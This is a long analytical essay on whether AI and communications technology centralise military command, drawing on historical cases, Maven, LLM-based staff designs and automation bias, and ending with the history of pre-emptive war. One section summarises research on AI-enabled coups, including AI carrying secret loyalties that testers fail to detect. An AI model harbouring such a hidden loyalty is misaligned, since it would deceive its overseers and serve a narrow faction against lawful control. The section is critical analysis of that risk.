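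But a better picture of the battlefield doesn't give a general more time. Payne doubted in 2015 that micromanagement was as common as officers said, because senior commanders have so little attention to spare. He suspected that subordinates more often held back because someone might be watching. In that case, surveillance by superiors could weaken initiative even if they never gave an order.

Central control also needs a working communications link, as the table's last row shows. CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, points out that enemies find command posts mainly through their radio and network traffic. It warns that officers who can't stop directing their troops over the air won't survive.

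A third group thinks AI could strengthen mission command. *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (Hinote, 2024) proposes that a commander and staff train "command algorithms" over thousands of simulations before a war, then give them to subordinate headquarters. If the enemy cuts communications, subordinates can still consult software that reflects what the commander wanted. Hinote, a retired US Air Force general, would leave the decision to go to war to people, but machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, and people could veto the results.

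He describes how this might work in a defence of Taiwan. Two command posts lose contact with headquarters and each believes it is now in charge. When they send a missile unit conflicting orders, its software rejects both, which prompts the posts to return to their assigned roles. He also expects failures, such as software that uses up scarce weapons too quickly, and wants subordinates trained to spot and correct them during the fighting.

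It is questionable whether Hinote's approach is still mission command, because his software would carry detailed preferences about targets and weapons, and he rules out switching it off and returning to human-only command. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that only the intent should be centralized. Delegating execution is not enough to define mission command, because even the rigid Russian system does that.

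Hinote's scheme looks more like pre-delegation with very detailed instructions. It would help in a short crisis because the commander would have made many of his choices in peacetime, when the staff has time to check them. Payne's objection also applies, since the government may want something different once the war begins.

### What happened in factories

All of these are predictions, and armies publish little data on who decides what. Firms have been through a similar change, and Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, measured it. They start from a theory of why organisations have superiors at all. Subordinates learn to handle common problems and pass the rare ones up. It is worth teaching a subordinate to handle one more kind of problem if

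a < f × h

where a is the cost of learning it, f is how often it comes up, and h is the cost of asking a superior each time. Technology that makes information cheaper lowers a, so subordinates handle more themselves. Technology that makes communication cheaper lowers h, so they ask more often.

The effects can be large. Suppose the most common problems come up at twice the average rate and the rarest almost never, and learning to handle every problem would cost 80 per cent as much as asking about every problem. Subordinates should then deal with 84 per cent of problems themselves. Halving the cost of communication cuts their share to 36 per cent, while halving the cost of learning instead raises it to 96 per cent. Halving both costs leaves it at 84 per cent.

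Bloom and colleagues tested the theory with data on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office approval, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers matched the answers to a commercial database of the firms' software.

The paper compared two technologies in particular. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software puts a firm's data on orders, stock, staff and finance into one system that managers can consult. Intranets are private networks that connect a firm's sites. In the 2013 version of the paper, ERP was associated with about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy for plant managers, and intranets with about 0.19 less. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size would move a manager from the middle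 of the sample to about the 58th percentile with ERP, or the 42nd with intranets. Design and manufacturing software was likewise associated with more autonomy for production workers, but intranets had no clear association with workers' autonomy.

Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been more inclined to buy ERP. To check this, the researchers used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP company, is based. Firms further away were less likely to have ERP, and their plant managers had less autonomy. Distance from Walldorf probably doesn't affect a firm's management in other ways, so this suggests that the software caused some of the difference in autonomy. This method's estimate is much larger than the one from the simple comparison, which is a reason not to rely on its exact size.

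The results contradict the claim that information technology always centralises decisions, at least in business. They also suggest asking whether a particular military system makes it easier to analyse information or to communicate it. A tool that helps a captain interpret sensor data resembles ERP, and a video link to headquarters resembles an intranet. Maven resembles both, because it analyses data and shows the results to users at many levels. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of computers per employee had no clear effect on plant managers' autonomy, as their theory would suggest for a technology that makes both analysis and communication easier.

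They also consider a machine that takes over routine problems entirely. If it handles the most common half of the problems in the example above, the subordinate's share falls from 84 per cent to 34, while the superior still deals with the remaining 16. Payne similarly predicts that decisions will move from junior people to machines, while leaders keep the exceptions.

The study is good evidence that different technologies move authority in different directions, but it provides little evidence about decisions that have to be made in minutes, because factories can take months to choose a new product. Factories also don't face enemies who jam their networks.

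### The telegraph

Unlike the factory study, military history involves enemies, but it too includes few decisions that had to be made quickly. In the cases below, from the Crimean War to Afghanistan, leaders who intervened usually had hours or days to decide. The cases are therefore a stronger test of whether better communications centralize control than of whether time pressure does.

A telegraph cable reached the Crimea in April 1855, a year into Britain and France's war with Russia. Messages from London and Paris, which had taken days at best, now took hours. According to Singer's *Tactical Generals* (2009), generals in England used the cable to send daily plans to the front.

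The French case is more revealing. In early May, General Canrobert recalled French ships already on their way to attack the port of Kerch, because Emperor Napoleon III had telegraphed that he wanted troops concentrated elsewhere. Canrobert gave up his command within two weeks. His successor, General Pélissier, complained about having to command from the end of a wire, resisted many of the emperor's instructions, and sent the expedition to Kerch, which fell before the end of the month.

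The cable and the emperor were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the generals. Napoleon had also wanted to interfere before the cable existed. Earlier that year he had planned to travel to the Crimea and take command himself. He could start sending orders once the telegraph was in place, but his reasons for doing so were political.

The telegraph seems to have mattered more in diplomacy. The historian David Nickles examines its effects in *Under the Wire* (2003). In November 1861 an American naval captain seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail ship, the *Trent*. The first transatlantic cable had failed in 1858, so the news took almost three weeks to reach London, and the British demand for the envoys' release took nearly as long to reach Washington. Lord Lyons, the British minister there, told the secretary of state about the demand informally some days before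 presenting it, which gave the Americans longer than the official seven days to respond. They released the envoys.

The delay gave both governments time to calm down and gave Lyons some control over the timing. Slow communication had done harm in June 1812, though. The British government announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions at the centre of its dispute with the United States, but the news was still at sea when the United States declared war on Britain two days later.

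Once reliable cables existed, foreign ministries could settle such details themselves. Bloom and colleagues use ambassadors as their example of a job that cheap communication diminished, from something like a viceroy who could decide on war and peace to something like a salesman. This happened to diplomats from many countries with very different governments, so one leader's taste for control can't easily explain it. But even without a cable, the British cabinet had decided what to demand over the *Trent*. The discretion that Lyons had and later ambassadors lost was mainly over timing and tone.

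The same century also produced mission command. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals developed it largely because armies had become too spread out and too fast for one person to direct a battle. Yet Defense One reports that Prussian generals complained of constant telegrams from headquarters. Both can be true, because the telegraph connected fixed headquarters much better than armies on the move, so central control grew where the wires reached and local commanders kept their freedom elsewhere. At Königgrätz in 1866, a rider carried the order that brought a second Prussian army to the battlefield.

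### Helicopters and target lists in Vietnam

By the 1960s, radio reached almost everywhere. In Vietnam, American commanders flew over the fighting in helicopters and talked directly to the troops below. The military historian Martin van Creveld writes in *Command in War* (1985) that a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling above him, the brigade commander above that, and the division commander higher still. Each wanted to know what was happening, and answering them distracted him from the battle.

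The decision-window model omits the time local commanders spend answering leaders' questions. If a commander needs 10 minutes to act and spends 15 answering questions, a 20-minute window closes before he can finish. A leader who only wants information can therefore prevent the person best placed to decide from acting in time, even if the leader makes no decision himself.

Van Creveld argues more broadly that commanders never have as much certainty as they want. They can respond by gathering and processing more information, or by organising their forces so that units need less of it to act. He thinks the second method has usually worked better. Centralising may make things clearer at the top, but it burdens people lower down, who have to report and wait. In Vietnam, headquarters demanded more information as their ability to collect it grew, and they ended up with more than they could use.

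This argument is more about organisation than technology, since the same radios could have served a less centralised system. Helicopters explain how so many senior officers could hover over one company. But those officers also had few big battles to direct, because the war consisted largely of small actions. They also had some reason to doubt the experience of battalion commanders, who typically held the post for only about six months.

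President Johnson and a few advisers approved targets for the bombing of North Vietnam, often at lunch on Tuesdays, because they feared that hitting the wrong ones might bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea. The target lists went round once a week, so this control didn't need modern communications. The reasons for it were almost entirely political and had little to do with helicopters or speed.

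### The *Mayaguez* rescue

On 12 May 1975 Cambodian forces seized the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship. Communist forces had taken over Cambodia and South Vietnam the month before. According to the Pacific Command's own history, *The SS MAYAGUEZ Incident* (CINCPAC, 1976), American leaders saw the seizure as a test of will that called for quick, decisive action. They also remembered the *Pueblo*, a US Navy ship whose crew North Korea had held for 11 months in 1968.

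The technology went well beyond what Johnson had used. A communications conference linked Washington, the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii (CINCPAC) and the local commander in Thailand. CINCPAC records that it let Washington directly control events halfway round the world. The local commander's first planning message said he would act on direction from the command centre in the Pentagon, which left out Hawaii. The Hawaii headquarters then sent its own message to put itself back in the chain of command.

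President Ford used the opportunity. The Department of War reported that Christopher Lamb, a researcher at the US National Defense University, said this was the only crisis or war a president had managed directly and solely through the National Security Council. While the council met on the night of 13 May, its members learned that a pilot thought he had seen Westerners on a fishing boat heading for the mainland. They discussed whether he should stop the boat, which was in fact carrying the ship's crew, and let it go.

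The next day, Marines landed on the island of Koh Tang, where planners thought the crew might be, and met far more resistance than expected. The Cambodians released the crew from elsewhere. According to HistoryNet, 18 American military personnel were killed in the operation and another 23 in a related helicopter crash in Thailand. CINCPAC records that the landing force lost some of its communications in a helicopter crash. Local commanders had better communications with Washington than with their own forces on the island, according to HistoryNet, so leaders in Washington could easily talk to a headquarters that knew little about the battle.

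Writers disagree about how much damage Ford's involvement did. *Abandon Ship* (Hughes, 2016) opens with the judgment of Ralph Wetterhahn, who wrote a book on the incident, that the president's office micromanaged the fight. Another HistoryNet article calls the idea that presidential micromanagement caused the fiasco a popular misconception. Bad intelligence about the island's defenders would have cost lives whoever was in charge, and holding fire on the fishing boat may have saved the crew.

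Direct control was also less complete than the communications suggested. The Pentagon didn't pass on Ford's order to fire on all patrol boats because it feared hitting the crew, and it cut back the air strikes he had ordered to free aircraft to support the Marines. Lamb thinks this saved lives. By Singer's account, the commander on the scene got so much advice from Washington that he eventually turned off his radios.

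The conference link made Ford's control possible, and politics is a better explanation than a shortage of time for why he wanted it. The crisis lasted three days, the National Security Council met four times, and the president had plenty of advisers in the room.

### Generals watching live video

In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones gave senior officers a live picture of the fighting, which Ford had lacked. Singer calls those who used it to run small actions "tactical generals". One four-star general proudly described watching video from a Predator drone for two hours until he was sure a compound was a legitimate target. He then ordered the strike and chose the size of the bomb. In another case, a brigadier general in Baghdad told a special forces captain four levels below him where to place individual soldiers during a hunt for an insurgent.

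The advocates of networked warfare around Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary from 2001 to 2006, expected that linking every soldier to a shared network would give junior units more initiative. Bloom and colleagues' theory suggests one reason they were wrong, which is that video feeds did more to make it easier for generals to solve captains' problems than to help captains solve them themselves.

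An army could cut its reporting time to two minutes and still have a leader who makes decisions based on a wrong picture of the battlefield. During Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, commanders watching al-Qaeda fighters cross a mountain mistook them for Americans, because the plans placed Americans there. In Iraq in 2003, General Franks saw no enemy units near some of his forces on a digital map and concluded that those forces were idle. They were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups too small to appear on the map.

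More than one person can also take charge from a distance. Singer describes a Marine officer in Afghanistan who received conflicting orders from three senior commanders: to seize a town 50 miles away, to seize only the road outside it, and to go no further than five miles from his base. The decision-window model has only one leader. With several, somebody has to work out whose order counts, which uses up some of the time that better communications saved.

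Singer's examples come mostly from interviews with frustrated officers, and he doesn't count how often generals stayed out of the way. He does explain why some interfered. The general with the video expected to take the blame if the strike killed civilians, and many generals look back on field command as the best part of their careers. In 2017 General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, said its leaders "micromanage and overly specify everything the subordinate has to do". Breaking Defense (2017) attributed this to a deep-rooted culture. Video gave generals the means to interfere, but their reasons for doing so would exist without it.

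In most of these cases the generals weren't short of time; the compound, for example, stayed in place for two hours. But central control could be slow when something urgent came up. An Air Force officer told Singer that potentially life-saving information sat in somebody's email queue for six hours.

*The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command* (Lamb, 2020) is the strongest challenge to the complaint about micromanagement. Lamb reviews American operations since the Second World War and concludes that civilian leaders interfered less than officers believe, and that too little oversight did far more harm than too much. He thinks the intervention in Somalia and the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran, both showed a lack of supervision, though writers have treated them as warnings against interference. He also blames an exaggerated fear of micromanagement within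 the military for senior commanders' reluctance to make brigades in Iraq adopt tactics that had worked elsewhere.

Lamb is mainly concerned with presidents and Singer with generals, so both could be right. By Lamb's test, leaders should step in when they can see something their subordinates can't, such as that a strike could wreck a negotiation, but not when they are relying on their own memories of combat. The general with the drone video probably knew more than the pilots did about the political damage of killing civilians, so by that standard he may have been right to decide whether to strike, but he had much less reason to choose the bomb.

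## How staff advice and operational commanders can be left out

Lamb's test works only if leaders find out what their subordinates know. Much of that knowledge reaches them through their staff and their operational commander, and a leader in a hurry can leave out either or both.

### What staffs and commanders do before a strike

Suppose a president wants to destroy 12 missile launchers tonight. The intelligence staff has seen eight of them in the past day, but its last pictures of the other four are a week old. The logistics staff can find only enough tanker aircraft to attack six. A military lawyer notices that one launcher is next to a hospital, and the planning staff asks what the enemy will do tomorrow with the launchers that survive. One officer says the whole attack is a mistake. The president may still attack, but he will probably change the plan and will know more about its risks.

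The tasks in this invented example are real. The U.S. Code's *§ 152. Chairman* and the next section make the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, responsible for preparing options and plans, including plans for supply and transport. The chairman must also assess risks and advise the president on operations already under way.

An operational commander knows what particular forces can do this week and has the authority to act on that knowledge. He can ask what an ambiguous order means, request more time, or suggest a safer way to achieve the same aim. He must refuse an order that is clearly unlawful. Unlike a staff officer, who can only argue, a commander who disagrees can delay the operation, at least until his superior repeats the order or replaces him.

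In June 1999, General Mike Jackson, the British commander of NATO's force in Kosovo, refused an order from General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe. About 200 Russian troops had reached Pristina airport before Jackson's own, and Clark wanted him to block the runways. Jackson said he wouldn't start the Third World War for him. Both men called their superiors at home, the order lapsed, and NATO negotiated with the Russians instead. Nobody can know whether blocking the runways would have led to shooting, but Jackson could delay the order only because it had to go through him.

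### Advisers and commanders in American law

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 162. Combatant commands*, orders go from the president to the secretary of defense and then to a combatant commander, such as Admiral Cooper at Central Command. The Joint Chiefs aren't in this chain.

| Position | Role | Commands forces? |
|---|---|---|
| President | Orders operations and can change the route that orders take | Yes |
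| Secretary of defense | Directs the combatant commanders | Yes |
| Combatant commander | Plans operations and commands the forces assigned to him | Yes |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Advises, and passes on orders if the president wishes | No |
| Other Joint Chiefs | Advise, and can send dissenting advice through the chairman | No |

Congress deliberately kept the Joint Chiefs out of the chain of command. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American leaders wanted the armed services to work together more closely after the Second World War but feared making the military too powerful. The Joint Chiefs still influenced operations until the 1980s. Some observers blamed confusion over who was in charge for the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran and for failures in Beirut in 1983. Congress clarified the chain of command in 1986.

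These rules give advisers little protection against haste. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 151. Joint Chiefs of Staff*, the chairman must present a colleague's dissent along with his own advice, but must also ensure that the dissent doesn't unduly delay that advice. Nothing in these sections requires the president to ask for advice. The combatant commander's place in the chain of command is more secure, but the chain applies "unless otherwise directed by the President".

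### Four ways around them

**There is no time to consult.** Leaders usually lose the slowest advice first, such as the opinion of a service chief who is on a plane or a lawyer's view of an unusual target. They can still hear from whoever joined the call, and the commander who receives the order can still question it. But on some of the nuclear alert calls that Blair described, nobody was there to contradict the head of Strategic Command.

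**Software gives options directly to the leader.** *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 study by Jensen and Strohmeyer for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one such design, the Relational Staff, in which AI agents replace the traditional staff sections. Several teams of agents each produce a complete plan within seconds, and a human, probably the commander, chooses between them. In the study's example, one team plans the defence of an area while another plans a pre-emptive attack with long-range fire.

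A leader with such a system no longer hears from the experienced person who dislikes the plan, or from the person who knows something that isn't in the database, such as that a supply officer always exaggerates his fuel stocks. The leader's own judgement remains, as does the commander's if the order still goes through him. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that the design is brittle because a commander without enough experience won't ask the right questions. They were writing about military headquarters, and the problem would presumably be worse for a head of government, who may have no military experience.

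**Orders go directly to units or machines.** The *Mayaguez* operation nearly worked this way. A president can lawfully arrange this and may have taken plenty of staff advice beforehand, but the operational commander loses the chance to ask for clarification, delay or refuse. A human crew can still refuse a clearly unlawful order, while an unsupervised armed machine has only the limits its designers gave it.

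The number of people matters as well as their rank. If ten people have to act on an unlawful order and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 89 per cent. With two people it is 36 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, although in practice one refusal may encourage others. Involving more people also creates more places where a proper order can go wrong, which is the always/never dilemma again.

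**The decision is already in a plan or a program.** On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from Iraq, killing both airmen. According to the British inquiry, the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and it matched the system's very broad description of a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had limited contact with a headquarters with a wider view. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had held their fire briefly, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

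In this case, engineers and officers had done the staff work years earlier, when they wrote the criteria, but nobody checked that the criteria fitted the aircraft overhead. Work done beforehand can be very thorough, as it was for Midnight Hammer, but it can also go out of date, as the data behind the strike on the school in Minab apparently had. A commander or crew with the power to stop an attack can catch such an error only if they have time to look and a source of information other than the plan.

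### Fewer people in the targeting cell

The XVIII Airborne Corps' figure of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 comes from a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). In these exercises, soldiers and software developers practise finding, selecting and firing at targets, first in simulation and eventually with live ammunition. Using Maven, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history.

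Maven mainly took over manual work. Before it, an Army fire support team had no easy access to satellite images, and staff had to collect data, request permission and match weapons to targets largely by hand. The software flags images for analysts to review and passes requests along, while the chain of command still approves each strike. The comparison is between 20 people in an exercise with practice targets and 2,000 in a real war, so it can't show whether the smaller staff would be as good at noticing that a building had become a school.

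Army leaders hope that Maven will help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 people would have 72 seconds of human attention for each decision, compared with two hours for a cell of 2,000. The larger cell would spend much of those two hours finding and copying data, so losing that time might do little harm. But 72 seconds leaves hardly any time to question a target as well as process it.

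In Probasco's example of the judgement that remained, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because the exercises gave them regular contact with the developers. That contact will be harder to maintain as the system spreads. According to CSET's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), the Pentagon was pushing in April to make Maven a formal programme and expand its role across the combatant commands.

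### What language models thought of three staffs

Jensen and Strohmeyer go further than Maven and compare three designs that might replace the traditional staff, whose numbered sections, such as intelligence, operations and logistics, date back to Napoleon's time.

| Design | What people do | Average score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Staff | A small staff guides a planning agent, while other agents keep adjusting the plan to events | 4.39 | Waiting for updates could delay decisions, and constant changes could weaken coordination |
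| Relational Staff | A commander or a few officers choose between plans from competing teams of agents | 3.90 | Relies on the skill and survival of very few people |
| Networked Staff | Small specialist sections each check the work of their own agent | 3.59 | Sections could work at cross purposes |

The scores came from AI. The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on doctrine, military history and sociology into Scale AI's Donovan platform. They then gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same prompts, asking how each design would cope with a Chinese blockade, a campaign of precision strikes and an amphibious landing. An average of ten officers discussed the answers in each of three workshops.

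The Adaptive Staff's lead was statistically significant, but this shows only that the models tended to prefer its description. No staff planned anything, so the scores can't support the study's claim that smaller staffs produced more workable options faster than large ones. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and want several years of experiments. They also had a stake in the subject, as CSIS's page for the study discloses that the Pentagon's AI office supported it and lists Strohmeyer as a director at Scale AI.

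The study is more useful for its argument about where people are needed. The Adaptive Staff scored highest, but it may not be the best staff for avoiding a campaign. Jensen and Strohmeyer think a Relational Staff could be safer early in a blockade, because experienced officers might read subtle political signals and hold back when the rules of engagement were unclear.

Using several teams of agents also doesn't guarantee independent opinions. If three human planners each have an independent 50 per cent chance of missing a flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5 per cent. Three teams of agents built on one model, with the same blind spot, could all miss it 50 per cent of the time. Jensen and Strohmeyer recognise part of this problem when they warn that a model's training could shape a staff's decisions as much as a persuasive briefing slide does.

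### "The machine said it was okay"

Automation bias could lead staff to stop using their own judgement, even if all of them remain in their posts. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which officers used Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

In one wargame about the Pacific, the organisers at first discouraged a team on a course for theatre staffs from using AI, because of problems in earlier games. The players turned to it as soon as they were allowed. It produced a plan that looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players realised this after 30 minutes, but one of them still defended the plan on the grounds that the machine had approved it. The team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

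In the other, student army strategists wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the software brought up Taiwan, and the lead facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a failure of machine reasoning in unfamiliar situations. But the students missed Taiwan too, so the episode is better evidence for having an experienced outsider in the room. The students' final proposal was much less aggressive than the software's first recommendation. If that pattern were common, leaders who took options directly from software would see more aggressive ones.

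Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models have since surpassed the one it came from. In a larger experiment, reported in Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew most were more balanced. Officers may behave differently from these members of the public, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could make the problem worse.

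Better software won't necessarily cure automation bias, because people have good reason to check a reliable tool less. The table below uses software error rates similar to those in the Air Force's trials and invented figures for the share of errors that the staff catches.

| Situation | Software's plans that are bad | Bad plans the staff catches | Bad plans that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software, sceptical staff | 30% | 80% | 6% |
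| Better software, trusting staff | 3% | 10% | 2.7% |
| The same software and staff in an unfamiliar crisis | 30% | 10% | 27% |

On an ordinary day, the better software produces better results even though the staff has nearly stopped checking it. The lack of checking becomes dangerous when the situation no longer resembles the software's training data. The start of a war between major powers would be such a situation, since there are so few examples to learn from.

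Staff labour is also harder to separate from staff judgement than the Maven figures suggest, because officers learn to judge plans by making them. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that staffs using agents could lose the understanding they gain from the slow work of planning. Wilcox and Metcalf point out that a person will still have to brief the plan and take responsibility for it. They want planners to think about a problem before consulting the software, and to stop using it whenever they no longer understand the plan. Both rules take time, so a headquarters that adopted the software to save time may be reluctant to follow them.

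### Rulers who don't trust their officers

Some rulers have reason to bypass their officers even when there is time to consult them, because an army strong enough to defeat a foreign enemy may also be strong enough to overthrow the government. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studies this problem in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), which compares North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq during their war in the 1980s. Rulers who fear coups tend to promote officers for loyalty, restrict realistic training, keep decisions at the top and discourage officers from talking to each other. These measures are known as coup-proofing.

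Tight control over generals makes coups harder, but it also makes armies worse at fighting. Saddam Hussein controlled his generals tightly early in the war with Iran. After serious defeats in 1986, he gave some of them more freedom and let selected units train properly, and in April 1988 Iraqi forces retook the Faw peninsula in less than two days. Iran was also exhausted by then, so the reforms weren't the only reason for the victory. Still, Talmadge's comparisons suggest that rulers have had to choose between protecting themselves from coups and having effective armies. Automation might appeal to rulers because it seems to offer both.

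The evidence on China is mixed. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, has collected complaints in the Chinese military press about the "five incapables". Some officers supposedly can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. These complaints are about competence and usually come with calls for better training. Software could help weak officers make decisions, or let senior leaders make more decisions for them.

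Distrust of officers' loyalty is built into the Chinese system in other ways. Commanders share authority with political commissars, and the Communist Party insists on absolute leadership of the armed forces. In October 2025 the Party expelled General He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces, officially for corruption. This distrust may give Xi Jinping a motive to rely less on generals, but it doesn't show that he wants AI for that purpose.

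Leaders can also get rid of unwelcome advice by changing the advisers. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff serves at the president's pleasure, and in February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Brown about a third of the way through a four-year term. The Congressional Research Service notes that, as of September 2026, the Army and Navy had acting secretaries and the Army's vice chief was doing the chief of staff's job. It says such changes could affect how well the government carries out its defence strategy. Advisers who expect to be dismissed may also say very little, even if they attend every meeting.

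### When a leader no longer needs people to agree

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument about distrust to people who want to seize or keep power illegally. Such people have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to use force and officials to run the state, and those others can refuse. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If AI could replace most soldiers and officials, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

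Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattack. They are mainly concerned with power at home, but the same reasoning applies to starting a war. A leader whose forces were mostly automated would have less need to convince generals that an attack was wise, and less reason to worry that crews would refuse to carry it out.

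This warning is about future forces. Today's armed forces still need huge numbers of people, as Maven's 100,000 users show. Automated forces would also give a ruler new people to worry about, namely the engineers who build, update and repair the machines. A dictator who had stopped trusting his colonels might end up depending on a few dozen programmers, any of whom could have inserted a secret loyalty into the machines. He might therefore keep rival human units, much as coup-proofing rulers do now.

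Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest designing military AI to refuse illegal orders and preventing any one person from controlling too much of it. AI that refused illegal orders would restore part of the check that a human commander provides. It would help less with lawful but foolish orders, such as a pre-emptive strike based on a misreading of the enemy's exercises, because few governments would buy weapons that could veto their policies.

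### Hasty staffs and extra options

Leaving out the staff would be less dangerous if the staff were the ones pressing for quick action. Military advisers pushed for action in both 1914 and 1962, and Butler thought the American nuclear system pushed presidents towards launching quickly. Staff officers also have professional reasons to value speed, since losing the initiative can lead to deaths. A leader with time to hear only one adviser might hear the case for striking now, and would then be better off with either more advice or none.

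Staff advice is most useful when it includes disagreement. The American rule on dissenting chiefs supports this, but dissent is easily lost when time is short. A government could protect it by assigning one person to argue for delay and giving them a fixed few minutes on every call.

Software might also give leaders more options. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) accepts that AI can speed up planning, produce several courses of action and reduce the mental burden on commanders and staffs. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) propose using AI to condense reports going up the chain of command and to turn decisions into short, clear guidance for units in the field. A staff with such tools might finish its work within the decision window.

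A leader with 30 minutes and 60 options has 30 seconds for each, so somebody has to choose which few to present. If officers choose, the software has made their advice faster and probably better. If the software chooses by ranking the options on their chance of military success, the leader may never see the proposal to wait an hour or to telephone the other side. Condensing reports involves the same kind of choice, and a summary could leave out a local commander's statement that he isn't sure the enemy is preparing to attack.

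## When leaders struck first and when they held back

Leaders in real crises have often waited even when striking first offered a clear military advantage. To judge whether a war was pre-emptive, it helps to ask whether the leaders who started it thought striking first would leave them much better off than letting the enemy do so, whether they believed an attack was coming soon, and whether that fear decided when they attacked. If they would have attacked that week anyway, the fear didn't cause the war, even if it was real.

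The answers differ a good deal between the best-known cases.

| Crisis | Did leaders see a military gain in striking first? | Did they expect an attack soon? | What decided the timing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, July 1914 | Yes, mistakenly | They expected war once Russia mobilised | Russian mobilisation, after Germany had already chosen to risk war |
| China, autumn 1950 | Yes | Doubtful; they feared a later attack more | The advance of UN forces towards the border |
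| United States, October 1962 | Very little | No | Kennedy chose a blockade instead |
| Israel, June 1967 | Yes | Historians disagree | The American attitude, a new defence minister and the cost of waiting |
| Israel, October 1973 | Yes | Yes, by that morning | Meir chose not to strike |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, June 2025 | Yes | No; the feared weapon was months away at least | Long preparation |
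| The same countries, February 2026 | Yes | Officials gave conflicting accounts | The attackers chose the date |

### How rare pre-emptive wars are

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (*International Security*, 1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter called a war pre-emptive only if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. According to *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, he found just three such wars since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea, and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The Correlates of War project, which kept the standard list when Reiter wrote, counted 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, so three would be fewer than one in twenty.

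Reiter thinks leaders use diplomacy to escape wars they don't want because they know that a crisis can create pressure to pre-empt. Attacking first also carries political risks, since other governments may treat the attacker as the aggressor, refuse to help it or form an alliance against it.

Governments also get fewer chances to pre-empt than the theory might suggest. Rivals can seldom be sure whether each other's preparations are aggressive or defensive, according to an essay from the Carnegie Council. A government planning an attack also tries to hide it, as RAND notes, so its victim rarely gets a clear warning. Automation might expose more hidden preparations through better sensors and analysis, which would give governments more chances to pre-empt, but it would do less to reveal what the preparations were for.

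Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist who has long argued that easy conquest causes wars, thinks there have been more pre-emptive wars than Reiter counts. He also thinks these wars were so devastating that their small number is little comfort. The second point seems fair, since one of the three wars Reiter counts is the First World War.

Great powers seem to have started more wars out of fear of future weakness than out of fear of an imminent attack. RAND lists eight preventive wars between major powers since 1792, which one side started to avoid a decline in its relative power. They include Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941. Analysts disagree about exactly which wars count as preventive, and Germany's war of 1914 is on both RAND's list and Reiter's list of pre-emptive wars.

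Leaders often don't attack even when they have a temporary advantage. In *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow examined whether states start wars to exploit such advantages. According to RAND, he found that Germany should have fought Russia well before 1914 if it was acting on this motive, but domestic pressures and worries about its reputation made starting a war difficult.

### Whether easier attack has meant more war

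According to offence–defence theory, wars become more likely when attacking is easier than defending. Many writers apply the theory to new military technology, so its record in explaining past wars matters for the claim that faster automation encourages first strikes.

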